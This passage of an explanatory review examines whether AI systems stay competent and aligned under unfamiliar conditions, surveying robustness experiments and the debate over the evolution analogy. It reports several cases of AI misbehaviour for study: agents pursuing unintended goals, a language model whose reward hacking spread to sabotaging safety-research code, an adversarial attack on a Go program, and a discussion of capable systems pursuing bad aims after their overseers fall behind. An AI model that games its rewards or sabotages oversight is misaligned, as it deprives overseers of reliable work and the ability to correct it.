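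Sotala is right that selection had no single fixed target, but Soares's worry can still hold without one. Old desires can have new effects when people gain new options. The same taste for sweetness that once led people to fruit now also leads them to diet drinks. For AI, the question would be whether training produces the intended aim or several simpler desires that usually have the same effect.

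Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species, which makes them a great success by any measure based on copies of genes. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by other animals, and we don't.

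Readers of his post objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not increase the total population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's offspring by 10% once all of them carry it. The gene will spread through the whole population, and a population that used to replace itself exactly will then shrink by 5.5% per generation (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945).

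The absence of ruined cities left by other species is also weak evidence. It may only mean that no other species became intelligent enough to build cities, which would leave us one example to learn from. Cannell himself acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss that example if our species had died out. The disagreement also depends on how success is measured, much as modern humans look successful by lifespan but much less so by birth rate.

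Byrnes accepts much of the criticism and tries to repair the analogy. He imagines a designer, Ev, who builds human brains 100,000 years ago, gives them drives such as hunger and curiosity, tests them in Africa and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control pills. In this version, the drives correspond to what developers build into an AI, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to its training, so the comparison no longer treats evolution as the training process.

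In his account, Ev was surprised because people generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build further on those. This loop gave them options that nobody had when she ran her tests, so humans produced their own distribution shift. They stayed competent because the same loop works on any subject, but nothing similar kept their behaviour in line with Ev's purpose. Byrnes thought that the AI models available in January 2025 couldn't run the whole loop by themselves to any significant degree. Models have changed since then, so this judgement may be out of date.

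Byrnes also gives the optimists' best argument, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to actions beyond its present abilities. Byrnes doubts that an AI's motives would stay the same as its understanding of the world kept changing. But he admits that close supervision would make a large difference, since Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years and developers don't have to do the same.

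In this dispute, Soares, Sotala, Cannell and Byrnes argue about what a capable agent will aim at, and mostly assume that it will stay capable. Pope is a partial exception, because he expects AI systems to struggle to extend their skills to a new field without data from it. Byrnes replies that people often make progress by judging which ideas make sense, as mathematicians did for centuries without software to check their proofs.

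Yudkowsky's point about correction may show where competence is most likely to survive. A chess player or a programmer discovers a mistake within minutes, but a military strategist or a legislator may wait years for clear evidence of one. An AI system could therefore stay very capable in fields with quick feedback while its judgement failed where feedback is slow. If its first serious mistake did irreversible damage, the correction would come too late.

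### Whose competence fails first

The people who oversee AI systems also learned their skills in past conditions. A change could weaken the systems, the overseers or both, with different results:

| | Overseers keep up | Overseers fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stays competent** | People can notice a bad aim and correct it | A skilled system can pursue a bad aim unchecked |
| **AI loses competence** | People notice the errors and stop relying on it | Errors spread, and people may be unable to take over |

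Lehman and colleagues give reasons to expect AI systems to lose competence. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the systems to stay competent while their aims go wrong, and they doubt that people could then regain control. Pope is more hopeful about human overseers because he expects progress to come in steps that allow experiments. Byrnes, who discusses the overseers most directly, thinks many optimists assume people will take part in nearly every step of the work, as they do when they use a chatbot. He expects this involvement to end once AI systems can make discoveries by themselves.

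Soares, Pope and Byrnes infer what will happen to the overseers mainly from what they expect of the AI, and none of these arguments uses measurements of how people cope with new conditions. The human evidence described earlier doesn't make up for this, because most of it concerns health, and Longman and Shaw's claim that industrial change is outpacing human adaptation is more about bodies and stress than about supervising machines.

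Applying a version of the moving-optimum model to AI oversight would require measuring how fast overseers learn and how fast new developments arrive. The overseers' lag is the amount they don't yet understand about the systems they supervise. To use hypothetical figures, if they close 20% of the lag each month while new developments add one unit, it settles at 1/0.2 = 5 units. If developments arrive twice as fast, it settles at 10. If the pace of developments grows by 10% every month, the lag never settles and eventually grows by 10% a month as well. Overseers who learn at a steady rate therefore fall further behind when the pace of change keeps rising.

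Overseers could use AI systems to learn faster. If that raised the share of their lag they close each month from 20% to 40%, they could handle twice the pace of change without falling further behind. But their understanding would then depend on the systems they are supposed to check. If unfamiliar conditions made the systems unreliable, the overseers would lose this help just when they needed it, and might not notice.

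The table also suggests that greater robustness isn't always safer. If developers followed Lehman's proposals and built systems that could handle surprises, they would reduce the danger from incompetent AI. But if a system has the wrong aim and its overseers have fallen behind, a breakdown may be the only thing that stops it, and a more robust system would keep running.

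## Tests of trained models on unfamiliar data and tasks

Experiments can settle part of the dispute about robustness, because researchers can test a trained model on data that differ from its training data. Much of this work used models that name the object in a photograph. These models are simple compared with today's AI systems, but the tests are well controlled. They help show whether larger models, or models trained on broader data, perform better in unfamiliar conditions.

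### Effective robustness

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard training and test set for image recognition. Researchers have since collected test sets with the same categories but different photographs. People do about equally well on the original test photographs and on one such set, ImageNetV2, but models trained on ImageNet do worse on ImageNetV2.

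The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new data, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They propose comparing each model with ordinary models that are equally accurate on the standard test:

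ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ − β(acc₁). Suppose that ordinary models with 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one, and those with 90% get 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points. If the shifted data are harder for every model, β is lower too, so the measure accounts for the added difficulty.

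Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Among ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs. Newer designs did better on ImageNetV2 only because they did better on ImageNet. Another 86 models used techniques meant to make them robust, but most of these techniques didn't help with natural shifts, in which the photographs are unaltered but come from a different source. Resistance to artificial noise or blur predicted resistance to natural shifts weakly at best.

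The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. Two models trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.2 points on ImageNetV2, so a large amount of data did not guarantee a gain.

High effective robustness can also come with worse performance. On neighbouring frames of a video, models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same kind of model without that training. Their effective robustness was high because they had become less accurate in general, and β is lower for less accurate models.

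### CLIP and the variety of its training data

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Without training on ImageNet, it could sort photographs into ImageNet's categories by choosing the category name that best fit each picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2 they lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

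CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the mathematical objective. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained one model on these photographs with their captions and another on the same photographs with the usual category labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust.

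Fang's team also ran the reverse experiment. They turned the captions of a varied set of photographs into category labels and trained a classifier on the labeled photographs without any language model. It did about as well as a model trained the way CLIP was. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the cause, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that nearly all of CLIP's robustness came from its more diverse training images.

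Their controlled comparison used weak models; the best reached only 31.5% on ImageNet with captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But other results fit the view that the training data explains it. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, though they keep part of their advantage. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did better than standard models only under natural shifts. If CLIP had acquired a general ability to cope with change, it should have done better on the other tests too.

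### Generalization or familiarity

Varied training data can help in two ways. A model trained on pictures of dogs in many styles and settings may learn to recognize dogs under almost any conditions, or it may see so many drawings of dogs that drawings are no longer unfamiliar. An ordinary test doesn't show which of these happened. The difference matters a great deal for transformative AI, because developers can't collect examples of events that haven't happened yet.

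Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, controlled which images CLIP models were trained on. They built a classifier that distinguishes photographs from renditions such as paintings, sketches and clip art, and used it to select 57 million photographs from a set of 200 million web images. They trained one model on these photographs alone and others on equally large sets that included renditions.

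| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A CLIP model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most tests of renditions, such as drawings, as one trained on random web images. The gap stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore came from seeing them in training.

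The models still generalized partly. Their 17.8% accuracy on one test, which has 200 categories, was far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions to make images unlikely to be found on the web. They point out that blur and compression errors, which used to be good tests of robustness, are common in web data. One of the new distortions rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They compared how well 58 image models and 19 people sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories.

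The best model did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on unfamiliar distortions, so these results are good evidence that image models have become more robust to some things they haven't seen.

But only the distortions were new, since the pictures still showed familiar things such as birds, boats and chairs. The comparison also used the best of many models, and most models did worse than people on some distortions. One strong model's accuracy on the sticker images rose from 25% to 67% after training on images with the same distortions, so familiarity made a large difference. Models and people also made rather different mistakes, so a person who checks a model's work may be unable to guess which images it will get wrong.

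### Shortcuts and larger models

A trained model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. Male jewel beetles similarly used brown dimples to identify females. In Waterbirds, a dataset for testing this problem, most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most of landbirds have land. A model can therefore do well on these pictures using only the background.

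Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on images like those in training, but only 32.2% of the time on the group of images they handled worst, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. The researchers tried three sizes, from 50 to 152 layers. Size made no difference on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. On a set of satellite images, the middle size did better than the smallest, but the largest brought no further gain. Once a shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples, those examples produce little error for training to correct. The network can then memorize the exceptions, and making it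 larger doesn't prevent this.

This is good evidence that a larger model won't necessarily drop a shortcut if its data stay the same. It is weak evidence about frontier models, because the largest network was only a few times the size of the smallest, while developers of frontier models have increased size and data together, by factors of thousands.

Changing what the model had to learn worked better. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of category y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), what images in each category look like, and then chooses the category with the highest value of

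p(x | y) p(y).

To do this well it has to account for the whole image, including the bird. Accuracy on unfamiliar data or the worst group improved on all five of the main test sets:

| Test set | Best ordinary accuracy under shift | Generative accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
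| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The figures for ordinary classifiers include methods designed to counter shortcuts, so the generative approach scored only half a point higher on CelebA. On CivilComments it lowered accuracy on familiar data from about 91% to 80%. It is also slow, because the image version runs its network 200 times to choose between two categories. The method favours the most consistent cue, which isn't always the right one, and in a simplified mathematical model its advantage disappeared when the researchers made the true cue noisier.

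In a control experiment relevant to the pretraining of language models, the team trained a model to predict both the words of each comment and whether the comment was toxic. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a model that predicted only toxicity. Learning to predict text didn't remove the shortcut, at least when the text came from the same narrow collection.

### Reasoning outside the training distribution

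Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning. If these steps reflect a general grasp of the method, a model should be able to combine familiar operations in new ways. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using puzzles simple enough that they could control everything the models had seen.

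The puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models got everything right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. In one test, training covered three of the four combinations and left out the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. In another test, Zhao's team reversed the order of the two operations, which doesn't change the result, and the models gave the right answers with the wrong steps. In both tests, someone who checked only the written steps would have misjudged whether the answers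 were right.

Some of the other tests were less fair. In one, the models trained only on the first operation and then had to use the second. A person couldn't work out an undefined operation from its name either. The test with the missing combination is better evidence because both operations appeared in training.

The original models were small, but a later version of the paper reports similar trends in models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and in two existing language models of 8 and 14 billion weights that were trained further on the puzzles. These are still small by the standards of 2026, and further training on a narrow task can itself make a model less robust, as it did with CLIP. The experiment is convincing about narrow training but can't show how far very broad training would carry over.

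Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that limits how badly a model can do on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training examples.

B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the new data differ from the old, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If B = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is at least 1, the worst possible result. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model failing completely on very unfamiliar data, but it doesn't predict that the model will.

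The failures were easy to repair, because the models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when it made up about 15 of every 100,000 training examples. This is encouraging for developers who can retrain a model, provided that they know which combinations are missing and can get examples of them.

A model's accuracy on new data is hard to measure without the right answers. Several methods try to predict it from signs such as the model's confidence. Suppose that on familiar data a model is right in 90% of cases and more than 70% confident in 90% of cases. If it is that confident in only 75% of cases on new data, one method would predict an accuracy of 75%. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 sets of unfamiliar data in *ODP-Bench*. Most worked well when the images had been artificially corrupted but generally failed when the differences from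 familiar data arose naturally. One likely reason is that a model can be as confident about a misleading cue as about a reliable one.

### Superhuman Go programs

In all these tests, the researchers chose the changes without an opponent in mind. A model that is very good on average can still have a weakness that an opponent can find. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Programs surpassed the best human players in the 2010s, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats KataGo, one of the strongest programs.

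Researchers trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It learned to let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then to surround the ring of stones KataGo had formed. KataGo treats this ring as safe until it is too late to save it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses easily to amateurs. One of the attack's inventors learned to play the strategy by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

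The attack could still win when KataGo searched for longer, considering up to ten million positions per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings were probably too rare in those games for it to learn to evaluate them. Searching more positions doesn't help much if the program evaluates them wrongly.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack then won 65% of games against the program of December 2023. The developer added more examples, and another new version won 56% of games against the program of May 2024, even when the program searched fairly deeply. The attackers changed the shape of the ring and the stones inside it, changes that a human player can easily handle. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and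 a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat the resulting programs.

The defences reduced the attackers' win rates from over 97% to 56%, and KataGo may also have improved since May 2024. But Go should be one of the easier settings in which to make a system robust, because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and practice games limited only by a developer's budget. Like the invasive species described earlier, KataGo generally succeeded but was vulnerable to a trap designed for it.

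### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

The Go program is still playing to win when the attack defeats it, but in goal misgeneralization a trained agent stays skilled and pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Soares's "sharp left turn" would be a large-scale case, and experiments have produced small ones.

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game where it had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

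In a second game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use, much as bodies store unneeded fat in Neel's thrifty-gene hypothesis.

Learning from others can fail in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it met an expert that knew the order, so it learned to follow its partner. When the researchers then paired it with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly.

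These agents had simple goals and little general knowledge. The intended goal was also ambiguous because the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's choice isn't very surprising. When Langosco's team moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the mistake became much less common. Developers can therefore often remove an ambiguity they foresee.

Later work found a related problem in a large language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model at the AI company Anthropic documents that described how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating could earn full marks. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

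The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, although it still cheated on them. A model's behavior in new situations may therefore depend on how it interprets its training as well as on which actions were rewarded. The experiment shows that misdirected competence can occur in a language model with broad pretraining. But the setup made cheating unusually likely, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary models would attempt sabotage.

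### Problems without a published answer

Researchers outside the companies that build frontier language models seldom know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell whether a problem is new to a model. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real programming problems from public software projects and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's solution works. The original solutions are also public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the solutions in training.

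OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

Training exposure helps most on problems with unfair tests, such as a test that accepts a solution only if it uses a function name the problem description never mentions. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembered the original solution would pass. Among models that already solve most of the fair problems, a higher score may reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

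Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty, if they really are unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them, but it had only located published papers that the person who maintains a well-known list of the problems had missed. AI systems have since produced new proofs for some Erdős problems. They can't have memorized proofs that didn't exist, so these results are strong evidence against the view that models only repeat their training data.

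New proofs are weaker evidence about how a system would handle unprecedented conditions in general. The rules of mathematics don't change, and a system can make thousands of failed attempts without harming anyone. Mathematicians can also check a proof, but many decisions in a changing society can't be checked this way.

Research with a less definite goal is a closer comparison. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

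This fits the idea that competence carries over best where feedback is quick. An agent soon finds out if its code doesn't run, but it gets no comparable signal when its experiment fails to answer the question. But the study covers only two cases, too few to show how common such failures are. The judges had already worked out their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to satisfy. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

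## Experiments on AI systems that adapt during use

Most models in these tests had fixed weights. A system that adjusts during use might cope better with unfamiliar conditions, much as plasticity helps an animal as long as its cues stay reliable. AI systems can adjust by learning from their input, updating their weights, or keeping notes.

### Three ways to adapt

In-context learning requires only examples in the model's input. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) told ChatGPT that Cat goes with 10 and Fish with 25, and asked what goes with Bird. It replied that two examples weren't enough to settle the rule. Given two more, Deer with 17 and Dog with 13, it worked out that the number is the word's length times the first letter's position in the alphabet, plus 1, which gives 9 for Bird.

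ChatGPT's weights stayed the same throughout. Like most language models, it is a transformer, a network that uses attention: for each word, it scores the other parts of the input it can use and mixes in information from them in proportion to those scores. By repeating this over many layers, a transformer can carry out something like a small learning procedure on the examples. Researchers still disagree about which procedures trained models use. The model loses the rule when the conversation ends, or earlier if the examples no longer fit in the text it can read at once.

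Test-time training changes a model's weights during use. A new case usually comes without the correct answer, so the system builds a training signal from the case itself, for example by hiding part of it and having the model predict that part. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on this signal, and the updated model answers the real question. The system either discards the update afterward or keeps it for the next case.

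Stored notes let a model use what it learned from earlier tasks. After a task, the model writes down what worked, and software later adds the relevant notes to its input. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. It wrote a short program that tried the combinations, then saved and reused it, and its success rate rose from about 10% to 99%.

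| Mechanism | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The model's calculations on its current input | Until the examples leave the input |
| Test-time training | Some or all of the weights | One case if the system discards the update, otherwise until a later update or reset undoes it |
| Stored notes | Text or programs outside the model | Until someone deletes or overwrites them, though they help only when software retrieves them |

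### Learning tasks that training left out

A model that seems to learn a new task from examples may only be recognising a variant of one it saw in training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training.

Goddard's team trained 12 small transformers on simple tasks. In each task, the model sees up to 50 examples, each consisting of ten numbers x and a weighted sum of them, y = w·x, and has to predict y for a new x. The ten weights, w, define the task. Every w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measures how different the tasks are. Each model trained on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed point, with a different φ for each model, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. At 180°, the training tasks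 cover the whole sphere. The team then tested every model on tasks from all parts of the sphere.

Below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from the region they had trained on. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including the region left out of training. With random noise in the answers, the switch came at about 135°. Networks with two, three and ten layers all switched at about the same angle, so the variety of tasks mattered more than depth.

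In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the possible tasks, because most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. Generalizing to the rest is therefore a smaller step than it sounds. But the switch came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%, so coverage alone doesn't explain the switch.

The transformers generalised because training had not made them optimal for their training tasks. A model that was optimal for tasks within 120° would have failed this test, because it would assign zero probability to all other tasks and answer each as if it were the nearest training task. For a task 55° outside the range, this gives an average squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

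On familiar tasks with few examples, models trained on a narrow range of tasks beat ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, because their training had already roughly narrowed down the likely solutions. The general models performed much like least squares.

Goddard's team also trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each to separate the effect of the tasks' variety from that of their number. Models trained on too few tasks for the range covered memorised those tasks and failed at any others. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range could learn new tasks only within that range. Models learned tasks from the whole sphere only when training had included both many tasks and a wide range.

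Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed under other shifts. In one, by Hill and colleagues, the test tasks were at right angles to everything in training. These tasks require components that never appeared in training, so the model is like a population with no genetic variation in the direction it needs to evolve. By contrast, a wide cap on the sphere includes tasks in all ten dimensions, so tasks outside it only require new combinations of familiar components.

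### Common and rare tasks in pretraining

Even when training leaves nothing out, some tasks are much rarer than others. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, first released in October 2025, derive a limit on the error of an ideal predictor that has learned exactly how common each task is. After T examples of a task θ, its expected error in identifying the task is at most roughly

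(C/T) × ln(1/π(θ)),

where π(θ) is the probability density of that task in pretraining and C is a constant. The predictor therefore needs more examples to identify a rare task.

If a single number defines each task and pretraining tasks follow a normal distribution, ln(1/π) is 2.9 for a task two standard deviations from the average and 51 for a task ten standard deviations away. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme tasks are less rare. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the figures are 3.7 and 9.7. The predictor therefore needs slightly more examples for the first task but only about a fifth as many for the second.

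Azizian and Hasan found the same trade-off in trained transformers. When every training step used a fresh task, models trained on normally distributed tasks did best under small shifts, while those trained on heavy-tailed tasks did best under large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared, because a small sample represents a heavy-tailed distribution poorly.

Learning was also harder when examples depended on one another. In one experiment, each value in a sequence depended on earlier ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong, but made almost no difference when it was weak. The records of a changing economy are closer to the strong case, since one year's figures depend heavily on the last.

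If pretraining gave a task zero probability, the ideal predictor's error on it never disappears, however many examples it sees. Goddard's transformers were not ideal predictors, and their imperfect fit let them exceed this limit on some tasks. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which ones.

There are firmer guarantees for tasks that pretraining did include. Ma and colleagues prove that the error on a shifted mix of tasks is at most

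4R√(SG) + 2H.

S measures the shift and equals 1 when there is none. G is the gap between the model and the ideal predictor on pretraining tasks, H is the ideal predictor's own error on the new tasks, and R is a limit on the size of the answers. If all the new tasks come from a group that made up 1% of pretraining, S is 100 and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. Making G a hundred times smaller would offset this, and developers can reduce G with a larger model and more pretraining. But if pretraining never included the new tasks, S is infinite and the formula puts no limit on the model's error.

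Ma's team confirmed this robustness in a 24-layer transformer that had to learn curves from 30 examples. In training, certain coefficients of the curves lay between −1 and 1. Restricting them to between 0 and 1 in the test hardly changed the error. The distribution of tasks did shift, but every test task was possible in training, so the experiment doesn't cover unforeseen events.

### When the examples are misleading

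The ability to learn from examples is itself a product of training, so it can be mismatched too, as it was in the infants described earlier who learned their tastes from formula. Training mostly rewards a language model for continuing the patterns it finds in a text. This works well if the examples in the text are correct, but it also leads the model to learn wrong answers if it is given them.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, examined which changes do the most damage. They analysed a simplified transformer on tasks like Goddard's. The model's calculations corrected for a change in the average of the inputs, so its performance did not suffer. Performance did suffer when the inputs varied by a different amount than before, because the model had learned how strongly to respond from the old variation.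 Noisier answers and an unfamiliar mix of tasks mattered mainly when there were few examples.

They also found that adjusting the attention temperature, a number that controls how evenly a model spreads its attention over the input, restored most of the lost accuracy without changing any weights. In the simplified model, if the inputs have four times their training variance and there are many examples, the best temperature is about four times the original.

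Demir and Doğan tested a real language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on science questions with example answers, some of them relevant but wrong. Raising the temperature, which spreads attention more evenly, improved the model's answers, and the best temperature was higher when more of the examples were wrong. A higher temperature makes the model less dependent on any one bad example, but it doesn't reveal which examples are wrong. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at detecting wrong examples.

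### Updating the weights

Test-time training got its name from work on images. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020), Yu Sun and colleagues built a network with two outputs that shared most of their layers. One output classified the object in a picture, and the other predicted how far the picture had been rotated. When a new picture arrived, the system made rotated copies, trained the shared layers to recognise the rotations, and then classified the object.

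No one had to label the new pictures, because the label was the angle by which the computer had rotated each one. On a newer set of photographs collected for a standard test, the update reduced the network's error rate from 16.7% to 15.9%. The gains were much larger when the system processed a stream of pictures with the same distortion and kept its updates from one picture to the next. The method works only if learning about rotation also helps the network recognise objects. Aerial photographs have no natural right way up, so the network may learn very little from their rotated copies.

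Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training to language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, their system hid one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. It also rotated, reflected and recoloured the grids to create more training examples. The system stored each puzzle's update in a small set of extra weights, which it did not carry over to the next puzzle.

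With test-time training, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. Combined with a method that writes programs, it solved 61.9%, about as many as the average person. In some comparisons, test-time training made a model six times as accurate. The puzzles suited test-time training unusually well because every pair of grids came with a correct answer and the researchers knew which changes to a grid would leave the rule intact.

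By the next year, systems that repeatedly revise a solution to a single puzzle dominated the ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls this a refinement loop. A loop can revise a program or a network's weights, and some successful networks had only 7 million weights and no pretraining. CompressARC, an extreme case, had 76,000 weights and learned only from the puzzle it was solving, but it solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its designers had built assumptions about grids and colours into the network, so it didn't start entirely from scratch.

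More recent systems help choose their own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The system then trains a copy of the model on these statements and rewards the model if the copy answers questions about the passage better. A model trained only on the passage answered 33.5% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage again. Training on its own statements as well raised this to 39.7%, and first rewarding the model for writing useful statements raised it to 47.0%. The rewards relied on questions with known answers, which a system in ordinary use often wouldn't have.

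Other work uses weight updates as memory. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues had a model keep training as it read a long text, by predicting each next word. At about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it predicted words about as accurately as a model that attended to the full text, and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at retrieving one exact detail because it had compressed what it read.

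Longer training on a single problem can produce new results. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open language model on one unsolved problem at a time, with a program scoring every attempt. The model beat the best known results on several problems, including one in mathematics and one in writing fast code for graphics chips, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Its many bad attempts did no harm because it needed only one excellent answer to each problem.

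### Drift, collapse and forgetting

A weight update can also make a model worse. A common method for images without labels adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more confident in its answers. This tends to help if the model is usually right, but if it often mistakes foxes for dogs in fog, the update makes it more confident in that mistake. If the system keeps the update, the next one starts from a slightly worse model, and the errors can build up.

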